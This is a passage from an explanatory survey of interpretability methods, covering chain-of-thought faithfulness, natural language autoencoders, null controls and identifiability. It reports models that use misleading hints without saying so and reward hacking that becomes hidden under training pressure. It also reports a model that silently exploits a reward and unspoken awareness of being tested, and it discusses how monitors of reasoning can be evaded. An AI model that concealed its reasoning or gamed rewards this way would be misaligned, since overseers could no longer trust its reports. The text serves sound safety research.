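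Users often see only the final answer, not the reasoning. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, compared the two in 10,506 cases where a model had followed a misleading hint. Someone who read only the answers would have missed the hint in more than half of these cases, and in 11.8% neither the reasoning nor the answer mentioned it. Young suggests in *Lie to Me* that models recognise the influence of hints and suppress it in their answers. Answers may also omit hints because they are usually much shorter than the reasoning and leave out most of it.

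### What silence is worth

A model's failure to mention a hint is weaker evidence that it ignored the hint if the model often leaves out hints it did use. Suppose a model is equally likely to use or ignore a hint, and never mentions one it ignored. The second assumption makes silence the strongest evidence it can be. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet then doesn't mention the hint, the probability that it used the hint falls only from 50% to 43%. For DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, the probability falls to 9%.

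Explicit statements can be much more informative. Models sometimes reward hack, getting a high score through a shortcut that the task's designers didn't intend, and some openly plan this in their reasoning. *CoT Monitoring*, a paper from OpenAI, reports that GPT-4o was very effective at spotting reward hacking in coding tasks when it could read another model's reasoning. It did much better than a monitor that saw only actions and outputs. This can work even when the reasoning is incomplete, as long as it often contains the plan.

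A hint can also influence the answer through reasoning that never mentions it. It might bias each step slightly towards B, so that the answer does depend on the steps, but a reader can't see why they favour B. *Thought Branches* (2025) investigates this by having a model continue its reasoning many times from different points and recording the distribution of final answers. If the share of B answers rises gradually from sentence to sentence, the bias has probably built up over the whole text. A sudden jump would suggest that it came from a particular sentence.

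Training can make a model less likely to mention its shortcuts, so their absence from its reasoning becomes weaker evidence that it didn't take them. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, separate from any production model, that penalised the model for shortcuts it openly discussed in its reasoning. In the passage that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent during training, while signs of reward hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of reward hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% at the end. In a comparable run after Google had hidden the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty on openly discussed shortcuts caused the decline.

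The earlier calculation shows that this weakens the evidence. If the probability of a hack was 50% beforehand, reasoning that doesn't mention one lowers it to 10% at the start of the run, but only to 27% at the end. The reasoning might look equally innocent both times, so a reader would need to know how the model was trained in order to interpret it correctly. A reader could easily mistake fewer mentions of hacking for progress, even though hacking had become more common.

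Models may leave out how they reached an answer even without a penalty on their text. Young reports a finding by Yanda Chen and colleagues that models that learned to exploit hints for reward through reinforcement learning mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

### Accounts given afterwards

*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) tests whether models disclose a planted influence. The researchers inserted sentences into a model's reasoning that told it to leave out something a reader would expect, such as Einstein's name, and gave a reason. Some reasons were extreme, such as hatred of humans, and others were mild, such as pseudo-scientific groups having co-opted his name. The inserted sentences influenced what the models wrote, but the models did not disclose this.

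People can also give false explanations of their own choices. Šekrst and Geld recount an experiment by Johansson and colleagues in which participants chose the more attractive of two faces. The researchers sometimes secretly swapped the photographs before asking for reasons, and many participants gave reasons for choosing the face they had rejected. Their explanations sounded much like those for real choices. The researchers could detect the error only because they had a separate record of the choice.

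An explanation that a model generates after its prediction can still supply a hypothesis to test. If the explanation for a rejected loan application is that the applicant's income was too low, a researcher can raise the income and see whether the decision changes. This is the idea behind forward simulation. If the decision does change, the evidence for the explanation comes mainly from the second output and would be just as good if a person had suggested the reason.

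### Natural language autoencoders

A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) reads a model's activations instead of asking the model about them. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, applied the method to several of Anthropic's Claude models. Like a sparse autoencoder, an NLA learns to copy activations through a restricted intermediate stage, but here that stage is English text. It has two parts, both adapted from the language model under study:

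1. The *activation verbalizer* is a full copy of the model. It receives a fixed prompt in which an activation h takes the place of one token's vector, and it writes a description z of four or five short passages.
2. The *activation reconstructor* is a copy with only the layers up to the one that h came from. It reads z, without seeing h, and produces an estimate ĥ.

Training minimises the loss

average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

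over many activations, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first scale to length 1. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, as a network does when it learns to predict known numbers. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning and gets a higher reward when the reconstructor's error is smaller.

The loss doesn't require the text to be readable or true. An unmodified copy of the model has never received one of its own middle-layer activations in place of a word, and at first it writes nonsense. Training therefore begins with a *warm start*. Claude Opus 4.5 reads passages cut off partway and guesses what a language model would be "thinking about" at that point. The verbalizer learns to write these guesses from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to recover the activations from the guesses. Later in training, a penalty discourages the verbalizer from straying far from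 this style. In early experiments without a warm start, some runs produced garbled text even as reconstruction improved.

The score for reconstruction is the *fraction of variance explained* (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. Always predicting h̄ gives an FVE of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. The warm start typically reached 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

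Three words are enough to reconstruct the hidden states of the small OR network exactly. Suppose a verbalizer writes "on" when at least one input is 1 and "off" otherwise. The best reconstruction for "off" is (0, 0), and the best for "on" is the average of the other three hidden states, (4/3, 1/3). Over the four binary inputs, without scaling the states to length 1, the FVE is 0.52. Adding a third word, "both", for the state (2, 1) raises the FVE to 1.

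### Editing a description

If a description captures something the model uses, it should be possible to change the model's behaviour by editing the description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this with a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". Claude Opus 4.6 finished the second line with "rabbit", and the NLA's description of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. In the description, the researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese". They then ran the original and edited descriptions through the reconstructor and used the difference between the two outputs to steer the model at the line break.

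With strong enough steering, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd. Replacing the activation entirely with one reconstructed from the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" in the older Claude Haiku 3.5. The Haiku test used an NLA for the layer where earlier work had located rhyme planning.

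A vector made from text about mice might only promote the word "mouse". A second experiment avoids this problem. Opus 4.6 had to give a random odd number, but its instructions also contained a formula that rewarded even numbers. It almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the descriptions to say that even numbers were penalised. Steering with the resulting vector produced more odd answers than steering with a random vector. However, small changes to the prompt altered the model's behaviour, and the experiment appeared not to replicate through Anthropic's public interface.

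The descriptions also contain many false claims. The NLA's description of an activation from a text about Korean historical records named a particular chronicle that the text didn't mention. Claims about a text's general theme were true more often than claims about details. For Opus 4.6, about 64% of claims about themes were true, compared with 28% for named people and things and 24% for details. The rate of false claims stayed roughly constant through training, even as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes, and they trust a claim more when it recurs in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens.

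### Does the model suspect a test?

Anthropic tests its models in invented situations before release. If a model recognises a test without saying so, its good behaviour there may not carry over to real use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs to look for this unspoken awareness in Opus 4.6. They took 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and had a language model grade the NLA's description of each. They counted a transcript as showing awareness if at least one of the 50 descriptions did.

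A control run of the procedure on 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work flagged two (4%), both conversations about designing evaluations. The rate was above 5% on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model never said that it suspected a test. Anthropic's announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), gives figures of 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, 16% for a test of destructive actions while coding, and below 1% for real conversations on Claude.ai.

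Because one description in 50 is enough to flag a transcript, the measure is sensitive to rare errors. If each description had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, the rule would wrongly flag about 5% of transcripts. Two flags in 50 transcripts are also compatible with a true rate from under 1% to about 14%. The count of 10 out of 16 is therefore less secure than the 26% for SWE-bench Verified, which is well above this range. The measure can also miss suspicion. In a blackmail scenario, the model said outright that it suspected a test in more transcripts than the measure flagged.

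Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made two further checks. First, they steered the model with a vector calculated from two matched prompts, only one of which said the model was being tested. Steering towards awareness raised the NLA's measure on all six evaluations they tried, and steering away lowered it. Second, they had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to sound more realistic. The measure fell or stayed the same on all 11, although several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

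Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue against simply asking the model whether it thought it was in a test, because it could then combine clues from the whole conversation that it had not combined while writing its response. It might also answer dishonestly. The verbalizer receives only one activation, so it has less information from which to draw such conclusions. But it is a complete language model and could still infer more than the activation contains.

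### Identifying an activation and describing it

Šekrst and Geld object that a good reconstruction doesn't show that a description explains anything. Their argument has four steps:

1. The reconstruction score depends only on how close the reconstructed activation is to the original.
2. To bring the two close together, a text only has to *identify* the activation, meaning that it lets the reconstructor pick out the right one. It doesn't have to *describe* what the activation does in the model.
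3. If part of a text makes a claim about what the activation does, that part affects the score only by shifting the reconstruction. A false claim that shifts it in the same way scores just as well as a true one.
4. An explanation of the model's behaviour has to be right about what the activation does, so a high score doesn't show that the text is a correct explanation.

In one example, an explanation says that an activation occurs with words like "sorry" and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough to identify the activation, so the second claim, the one that would interest a reader, could be wrong without lowering the explanation's score.

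The small network supports the second and third steps. The OR network has the same hidden states as the textbook's XOR network, so an NLA trained only on those states could get the same score for both. Its text for (2, 1) might be "both inputs are 1, so the output will be 0". This identifies the state perfectly in both networks, but the part about the output is true only for XOR. A real verbalizer starts as a copy of the whole model, including the layers after h, so it may contain information about what an activation does, but it doesn't have to use that information to score well.

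Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims from a description hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones. The trend was noisy, and they tested only claims about the input text. False claims related to the text also mattered more to reconstruction than unrelated ones. Šekrst and Geld take this as a sign that the score rewards closeness to the right activation, and that true claims do better because they tend to be closer.

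Later experiments on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, changed the warm start. When Claude's guesses were normal, the finished NLA had an FVE of 0.70. When researchers told Claude to write false statements instead, the FVE was 0.68. But both NLAs scored low for truth when a language model checked their claims against the original text. The first averaged 21% after the warm start, and reinforcement learning lowered this to 7.6%. The second averaged 0.7% at the end of training.

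Training can remove parts of the warm start. In another run, Claude ended every guess with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage, and training removed it within 100 steps, presumably because a sentence that never varies carries no information about a particular activation. False statements that vary with the text can survive because the reconstructor can learn to use them as a code. The false guesses also usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. An NLA whose warm start used only the final passage of each guess, which describes the last token, reached an FVE of 0.67, so this passage may account for most of the reconstruction accuracy.

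This is strong evidence that a high FVE doesn't make a description true, at least for a small model. Larger NLAs may be more reliable. The NLA for Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE of 0.61 but made true claims much more often than either of these.

### How far the independent checks reach

The objection is a convincing criticism of the score, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also treat the descriptions as hypotheses and check them by other means. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in another language, such as Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, as if the model were treating the user as a native speaker. This led the researchers to look for, and find, training examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the reply was still in the original language. These faulty examples are evidence, independent of the NLA,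 of a cause of the language switching.

In another case, researchers rigged a tool to return 492 for a calculation whose correct result was 491. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool. An attribution graph, made with the same method as the Dallas example, showed this too. This agreement supports a claim about what an activation did, although the graph also depends on a replacement for the original model.

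Anthropic also tried the method on a model that researchers had given a hidden motivation, so they knew the correct answer. An AI auditor with an NLA found the motivation in 12% to 15% of attempts without access to the training data, compared with less than 3% for an auditor with other tools. The NLA started as a copy of this model, so the verbalizer's own weights contained information about the motivation, and its explanations might have included the motivation whatever activation it received. But explanations from NLAs trained on a later layer didn't include it, which suggests that the activations mattered too.

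The checks on suspicion of a test are weaker evidence, showing only that the descriptions respond to some difference between evaluations and ordinary use. Šekrst and Geld point out that an activation representing an artificial prompt or the format of a benchmark would respond to the same changes. The steering experiment makes format alone a less likely explanation, because its vector came from a statement about being tested. But a model can represent the idea of a test without believing that it is in one, as it presumably did in the two flagged conversations about designing evaluations. Researchers can't look up what the model believed, and they have no planted answer to compare the descriptions with when they suspect that a released model has a hidden goal.

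Šekrst and Geld propose testing individual claims with the NLA itself. An analyst would edit only the part of a description about what an activation does, then run both versions through the reconstructor. If the result doesn't change, the score gave that part no support. If it does change, the analyst can steer the model with the difference and see whether its behaviour changes as the claim implies. The experiment with even numbers resembled this test, but Šekrst and Geld note that the model may have responded to the vector as it would to a new instruction that even numbers are penalised. A better test would have to include a case where the description and such an instruction lead to different predictions.

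## Controls and stated assumptions

A null control repeats an analysis with the claimed cause removed. Any effect that remains does not depend on that cause, so a result supports the claim only by the amount it exceeds the control. In a hypothetical example, a probe predicts sentiment from a trained network's activations with 80% accuracy, where guessing would score 50%. If the same kind of probe scores 75% on a network with random weights, only 5 of the 30 points above chance are evidence that the network learned anything about sentiment during training. Randomising weights to test saliency maps and training a probe on random labels are both null controls.

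### The dead salmon

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that researchers should use such controls routinely, and takes its name from a brain-scanning experiment. In *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues report putting a dead salmon in a scanner, showing it 48 photographs of people in social situations and asking it what emotion each person was feeling. They compared the signal during the photographs with the signal during rest, separately for each voxel (a small block of the scanned volume). At a threshold of p < 0.001, which chance alone passes about once in a thousand tests, they found an active cluster of 81 cubic millimetres in the salmon's brain cavity and a smaller one in its spinal column.

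A typical scan has about 130,000 voxels, so about 130 of them would pass this threshold by chance. When Bennett and colleagues corrected for the number of tests, no active voxels remained, even at lenient thresholds. Software for the correction was widely available, but about a quarter of the relevant studies in the journal *NeuroImage* in 2008 did not use it.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses a BERT language model with random weights, which has learned nothing, as its equivalent of the salmon. The researchers ran 300 film reviews through the model and averaged the word vectors of each review. Several patterns in the activations correlated with whether a review was positive (p < 0.05), and a simple probe predicted sentiment better than chance.

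The researchers deliberately left the correlations uncorrected and don't expect them to survive correction. The probe's success is harder to dismiss. Even a random network gives each word its own starting vector, so the average vector for a review can contain traces of words like "awful", which a probe can learn to recognise.

A larger experiment compared probes on the trained BERT with probes on 100 randomly initialised copies, using 1,000 reviews. The p-value was

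p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (1 + number of random networks)

With 100 random networks, the lowest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. With 20, the p-value could still fall below 0.05. Every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing by a wide margin, but no layer did significantly better than the random networks. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random networks.

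Another test probed the language model Pythia-160M for the latitude and longitude of places. As a control, the researchers kept the model's trained word vectors and randomised the layers above them. A probe on the word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variance in location, and passing the vectors through the random layers lowered this to about 38%. Probes on the trained model's final layers did clearly better than those on the random layers, which supports the claim that the trained layers had learned something about geography.

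The sentiment results mean that we can't conclude from the probe's score that BERT's training put information about sentiment into its activations. The activations may still contain that information.

### Four kinds of failure

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes four ways in which an explanation can go wrong:

- *Estimation error*: the result depends on the particular examples, random seed or settings, or on chance across many uncorrected tests.
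- *Misspecification*: even the best explanation of the chosen type fits the network poorly. For example, no weighted sum of x1 and x2 gives the small OR network's output on all four binary inputs, even with a constant added.
- *Non-identifiability*: several incompatible explanations fit the evidence equally well.
- *Mismatch between measurement and claim*: the researchers measured something other than what they claim, as when they treat decodable information as used.

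A randomised network is most useful against mismatch because it reveals when a score reflects information already in the input rather than something the network learned. It can also expose some estimation error, since an analysis that finds patterns in noise will find them in a random network too. Repeating the analysis measures estimation error more directly, but *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) notes that researchers seldom report uncertainty for circuits. As an exception, Anani and colleagues repeated their procedure 40 times with different random seeds on 100 classes of images. On average, two circuits for the same class shared 97% of their combined parts.

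Detecting misspecification requires measuring how much of the network's behaviour the best explanation still gets wrong. Non-identifiability can remain after any number of null controls, because two rival explanations may beat the random network by the same margin. Null controls can miss even mismatch. If a trained network beats a random one, training has made the information easier to decode, but the output may still not depend on it.

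### A cause that explanations leave out

*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) uses null controls to study explanations that a model gives after answering. If an explanation leaves out something that caused the answer, the model may have made up a reason from the answer alone, or the cause may have influenced the explanation without being mentioned in it. A reader can't tell which happened from the text alone.

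The experiment planted a known cause in 2,116 multiple-choice questions. A sentence before each question said an expert had chosen a particular option, which was always wrong. In three models, this raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points, from a baseline of about 22%. The models then had to explain why they chose the option. Three of the four models tested credited the expert in at most 1.8% of cases, and the fourth, Qwen3-8B, did so in 6.4%.

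Researchers commonly offer three signatures as evidence that a computation uses a variable. Each has another possible cause, so each needs its own control:

| Signature | What researchers observe | What else could produce it | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | A few parts carry most of the effect | Those parts matter for writing any text | Random parts of the same type from the same layers |
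| Transport | Copying activations from the answering run changes the explanation | Any foreign activation would change it | Activations from a run where the expert chose another option |
| Recoverability | A direction in the activations reveals which option the expert chose | The information is present but unused | A direction fitted to scrambled labels |

For the last two, the evidence is the difference

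Δ(target) − Δ(null)

Here Δ is how far an intervention moves the model's prediction of the explanation's first word, divided by how far changing the option named in the sentence moves it. A Δ of 1 means the intervention had as much effect as changing the option.

Attribution had worked well for answers in earlier tests with a different hint. In those tests, 24 of 476 parts recovered 91% of the hint's effect, 2.85 times as much as random parts did. For explanations, the ratio was only 1.85, below the minimum of 2 set for the test.

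Transport looked successful in the first test, with a Δ of 0.194, but activations from a run where the expert had chosen a different option gave 0.189. Part of the problem was that the procedure copied activations to the wrong positions in the text. After Eftekharizadeh corrected this, the difference between the two was −0.0017 (95% confidence interval −0.041 to 0.022).

The strongest case was recoverability in Llama-3.2-3B. A direction fitted to some of the questions predicted how the activations would change on the others with an R² of 0.95, where 1 is perfect. Erasing this direction gave a Δ of 0.0028, while erasing random directions with the same statistical spread as the activations gave about −0.0007. Erasing directions fitted to scrambled labels gave between 0.0017 and 0.0022, or 61% to 76% of the effect. With only the random directions as a control, the effect would have looked specific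 to the expert's choice.

That leaves a difference of about 0.001, which was reliably above zero in two of three repetitions. The result failed because a rule fixed in advance required the null to reproduce less than half of the effect, even at the upper end of the confidence interval. Half is an arbitrary limit, and someone who uses only the subtraction could say that a small specific effect remained, about 0.1% of the effect of changing the sentence itself.

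Of the other two models in the main experiment, Qwen3-1.7B showed no measurable effect. The effect in Qwen3-8B was about 0.01% of the sentence's own effect, which also failed the rule.

Llama-3.2-1B, tested later, partly passed. Replacing the activation along the fitted direction with its value from a run where the expert chose another option gave a Δ of 0.00047, and the scrambled directions reproduced only 16% to 23% of this effect. But the replacement changed the activations about three times as much along the fitted direction as along the scrambled ones, and about twelve times as much as along the random ones. If effects grow in proportion to the size of the change, equally large changes along the scrambled directions would have reproduced roughly 40% to 65% of the effect, so the model may have passed because the changes along the fitted direction were larger.

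### Why a failed control leaves the question open

Eftekharizadeh concludes from the failed experiments only that the use of the expert's opinion is "not established". The experiments changed single directions at one position or copied whole parts of the network. If the explanation uses the opinion through several positions at once, or in a nonlinear form, these tests could have failed even though the opinion was used. The results are then about equally probable whether or not the explanation uses the opinion, so by the law of likelihood they support neither hypothesis.

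A failed test counts against a claim if the test reliably detects real effects of the expected size. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) therefore includes a positive control, a case where the effect should be present. It compares steering vectors with three kinds of null vector, adjusting the strength so that every vector disturbs the model's output on unrelated text equally. A vector that makes a model continue in French passed the full test in both Qwen3-14B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which shows that the test can be passed. A vector meant to stop Qwen3-14B from flattering users failed, but Luo and colleagues don't treat this as evidence that the vector lacks a specific effect, partly because they don't know how sensitive one component of the test is.

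### Removing too little or too much

A good null control removes the claimed cause and keeps everything else the same. Random directions often remove too much, because they have none of the structure of real activations. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) compared a steering vector for one task with other vectors of the same length. In a Qwen model, the task's own vector had an effect of 0.544 and a random vector only 0.175, but a steering vector for a different task had an effect of 0.665. In a Llama model, the effects were 0.824 for the task's own vector, −0.316 for the random vector and −0.028 for the different task's vector. Among the vectors tested, the effect was therefore specific to the task's own vector in Llama but not in Qwen.

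Scrambled labels can have the opposite problem of leaving some of the cause in place. Luo and colleagues compute their anti-flattery vector by averaging the differences between paired activations. For the scrambled version, they reverse the sign of each difference at random before averaging. Suppose three differences all lie along one direction, with lengths 1.0, 1.1 and 0.9. Reversing the last gives an average of length 0.4 in the original direction, which is identical to the real vector after rescaling.

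About a quarter of the 320 scrambled vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the real one. Four had a larger effect than the real vector, all with similarities above 0.8. So the real vector failed this control partly because some scrambled vectors were nearly copies of it. Eftekharizadeh scrambled labels differently but also built the null directions from the real activation differences, so some of the 61% to 76% could arise the same way.

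The patching procedure itself may also change the output. *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026) compared each real patch with a patch for the wrong operation, 32 random patches of the same size, and four patches that should have no effect, such as replacing an activation with itself.

In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) steered four models on seven behaviours, including refusal and flattery. The steering vectors did substantially better than three controls: random vectors of the same length, vectors computed from shuffled labels, and vectors matched for their side effects. This is good evidence that the steering depends on what the vectors encode, but not that each vector is the model's only mechanism for a behaviour.

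### Validation is not identification

Available controls can't settle some problems, so researchers have to state an assumption. In Eftekharizadeh's experiment, changing the expert's choice also makes it disagree with the answer the model has to explain. An effect could come from this change in agreement rather than from which option the expert named. Eftekharizadeh acknowledges this and doesn't claim that any effect is specific to the option.

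Lin and Liu want every paper that makes causal claims about a network's mechanisms to be this explicit. Their slogan is "Validation is not identification". A validation metric, such as the size of a patch's effect, measures what happened in an experiment. Identification assumptions are the conditions under which that result singles out the claimed mechanism. In the three-unit network with a dormant pathway, for example, the misleading direction passed validation perfectly, although it doesn't carry the input to the output in normal runs.

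Lin and Liu list the main assumptions behind each method. Results described earlier show how those for patching and sparse autoencoders can fail:

| Method | Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Patching | The circuit includes every pathway behind the behaviour | Another layer takes over when one is disabled |
| Patching | The patch doesn't activate other pathways | It activates a dormant unit |
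| Patching | The score captures the behaviour of interest | A probability already near 0 hides parts that work against the answer |
| Sparse autoencoder | The latents are the network's own features | Autoencoders with restricted, partly random directions edit the network just as well |
| Sparse autoencoder | Features can't be divided further | A latent for Einstein splits into science, famous people and Germany |
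| Sparse autoencoder | Each latent represents one concept | A latent is also active on texts that its label doesn't cover |
| Sparse autoencoder | The latents include everything that matters | A larger autoencoder has a latent for "make sure" that a smaller one lacks |

They then audited ten well-known papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders, probing and related methods. None had a section devoted to identification assumptions, though six discussed some assumptions. Five papers used a validation metric to support a causal claim without stating the assumptions the claim needed, and three did so partly. The other two, which kept the metric and the claim separate, were both critiques of existing methods.

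The audit is weak evidence about the field as a whole because Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately and only one person classified them. They extended the audit to 30 papers with two coders, but the coders saw only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue. The extension also found no dedicated sections, but this adds almost no evidence because an abstract can't show what sections a paper has. The coders also agreed poorly on whether papers disclosed their assumptions, scoring 0.26 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Between 19 and 26 of the 30 papers substituted validation for identification, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved the coders' disagreements.

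A causal conclusion needs its assumptions however many papers omit them, so the argument doesn't depend on these counts. Lin and Liu propose that authors say whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, list the assumptions, test at least one and explain what would change if it were false. For the circuit that completes sentences about Mary and John, the list would include the assumption that patching doesn't activate parallel pathways. Reviewers could then have asked for a test of that assumption before critics raised the problem. One objection is that authors will paste in standard paragraphs. Lin and Liu want reviewers to look for assumptions that some result could contradict, but that would help only if reviewers know the methods well.

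### Hypothesis tests for circuits

Some assumptions about circuits can become statistical tests. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned three ideals into tests:

- *Equivalence*: the circuit and the full model should each do better than the other on about half of the inputs. They allowed anything from 40% to 60%.
- *Independence*: once the circuit is removed, the performance of what remains should be statistically unrelated to the full model's performance.
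- *Minimality*: removing any connection from the circuit should usually matter more than removing a connection that the researchers had added at random.

They applied the tests to two circuits that programmers had built into small networks, and to four that researchers had found in trained ones:

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both built-in circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
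| Induction (continuing a repeated sequence) | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring (naming the next variable in a description of code) | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Mary and John | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than (completing a range of years) | Fail | Fail | Fail |

In all three tests, a circuit passes unless the data show a clear departure from the ideal, so a pass may mean there was too little data to detect one. Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often the equivalence and independence tests miss real departures. Failures are more informative, but the equivalence test ignores the size of the differences. A circuit that scores 0.01 below the model on every input fails, while one that scores 10 above the model on half of the inputs and 10 below it on the rest passes.

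The two circuits that failed all three tests still reproduced the model's behaviour much more faithfully than a null control, random circuits with 90% of the model's connections. Both also contained connections they didn't need, since removing about half from the greater-than circuit, or about 20% from the Mary and John circuit, hardly affected faithfulness.

Shi and colleagues also measured the damage from removing a circuit. When they replaced activations with ones from prompts with swapped words, removing the entire model did less damage than removing only the circuit, for both the greater-than and the Mary and John tasks. This didn't happen when they set activations to 0. They conclude that measuring this kind of damage isn't enough to judge a circuit.

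Statistical tests like these use a sample of inputs. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) instead proves properties of circuits in image models over a whole continuous range of inputs.

### Rules fixed before the results

Running many tests makes false positives more likely, which is the salmon problem again. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) ran 160 tests on how circuits function, and 38 remained significant after correcting for false discoveries. But a correction only accounts for the tests that researchers include in it. Someone who tries 20 independent analyses on pure noise has a 64% chance that at least one will pass a 5% threshold, and could then report only that one.

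Preregistration makes this harder because researchers record their hypotheses, analysis and criteria for success before they see the data. Several studies of neural networks did this in 2026. *Do Active SAE Feature Planes Carry More Holonomy?*, a study of sparse autoencoders, published the full history of its plan, including one revision made before any experimental data were seen. *Natural Ungrokking* lists every prediction as passed, failed or impossible to score. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* identifies which of its analyses were unplanned. Luo and colleagues kept their negative verdict on the anti-flattery vector even after discovering how similar the scrambled vectors were to it.

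Eftekharizadeh's results show why this matters. In the data used to finalise the method for Llama-3.2-1B, erasing the fitted direction had an effect of 0.0018, reliably above zero. In the test data, which Eftekharizadeh analysed only once, the effect was −0.0006 and not distinguishable from zero.

*Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) answers objections that also apply to interpretability. One is that preregistering experiments on AI systems is pointless because they are so easy to run that anyone can run another. The paper replies that this makes it easier to keep trying until something works, and that readers can't see the failed attempts. Another objection is that any single preregistered analysis is an arbitrary choice among many. This objection is serious for circuits, where defensible analyses often lead to different claims. Preregistration stops researchers from choosing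 the most favourable analysis afterwards, but they still have to run other reasonable analyses to check whether the result depends on the one they chose.

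## When several mechanisms fit the same evidence

An explanation is *identifiable* if it is the only one that fits the evidence and meets the criteria for judging explanations. The idea comes from statistics. Suppose a model has the form y = abx, and y is always 6x in the data. Then ab must be 6, but a and b could be 2 and 3 or 1 and 6, and more data of the same kind can't determine which.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes two reasons why an explanation of a neural network may not be identifiable. In *underspecification*, the data are too limited to tell apart the many descriptions that fit them. In *overdetermination*, the network contains several pathways, each of which can produce the behaviour on its own.

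### Two networks with the same outputs

The small OR network has a twin with only one hidden unit, k:

k = ReLU(1 − x1 − x2)

y = 1 − k

As long as neither input is negative, both networks output x1 + x2 when this sum is below 1, and 1 otherwise. Inside, they work differently:

| Input | OR network, (h1, h2) | Twin, k | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| (0, 1) or (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 | 1 |
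| (1, 1) | (2, 1) | 0 | 1 |

The OR network's h2 detects that both inputs are 1, while the twin's k detects that both are 0. At (1, 1), k is inactive, and the twin outputs 1 by default.

Inputs and outputs in this range can't separate the two accounts. Gradients, removal scores and Shapley values don't help either, because they depend only on the function, which is the same for both networks in this range. A negative input would reveal the difference, since (−1, 0) gives 0 in the OR network and −1 in the twin, but many real inputs, such as word counts, can't be negative. Anyone who can read the weights can tell the networks apart immediately.

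### Two pathways in one network

Access to the whole network doesn't guarantee a unique explanation. In an example from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, the input is 0 or 1, units A and B each copy it, and the output is 1 if A or B is 1. To test a circuit, an analyst sets every unit outside it to 0 and checks whether the output is still right. The circuits with only A, only B, and both units all pass.

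Requiring the smallest circuit still leaves two candidates, A alone and B alone. Swapping the two units doesn't change the network, so we can't choose between them with any rule that treats the units alike.

A different intervention can distinguish these explanations. If the analyst sets A to 1 while x is 0, the network outputs 1. The circuit with B alone leaves A out, so it wrongly predicts 0. Setting B to 1 rules out A alone in the same way, leaving only the circuit with both units. Adding tests can only shrink the set of explanations that fit perfectly, but the analyst has to know which tests to add. That is easy with two units and much harder in a large network, where a pathway may matter only in some contexts.

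### Counting every explanation

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough that they could check every candidate explanation. Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three units each, trained to compute XOR. They tested two strategies that researchers use on larger models.

The first strategy finds a circuit and then interprets it. Méloux and colleagues ran every possible subnetwork with the rest of the network removed, and 85 of them computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for logic gates, such as AND or OR, that fit each unit's activations and the interpretations of earlier units. The circuits had an average of 535.8 such interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

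The second strategy starts with an algorithm, here a logical formula for XOR such as "x1 or x2, but not both", and looks for it in the network. Méloux and colleagues tried only two formulas in this example. They searched for groups of units that could represent each formula's intermediate steps. They kept the mappings from steps to units that had perfect interchange intervention accuracy, except those already covered by a broader mapping. This left 159 mappings, with some for each formula. By these criteria, neither the algorithm nor its location in the network was unique.

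They repeated the experiment with many networks, varying the number of units in each hidden layer. These are the median numbers of explanations, not counting networks where the search found none:

| Strategy | 2 units per layer | 5 units per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit first | 38 | 910,000 |
| Algorithm first | 8 | 3,700 |

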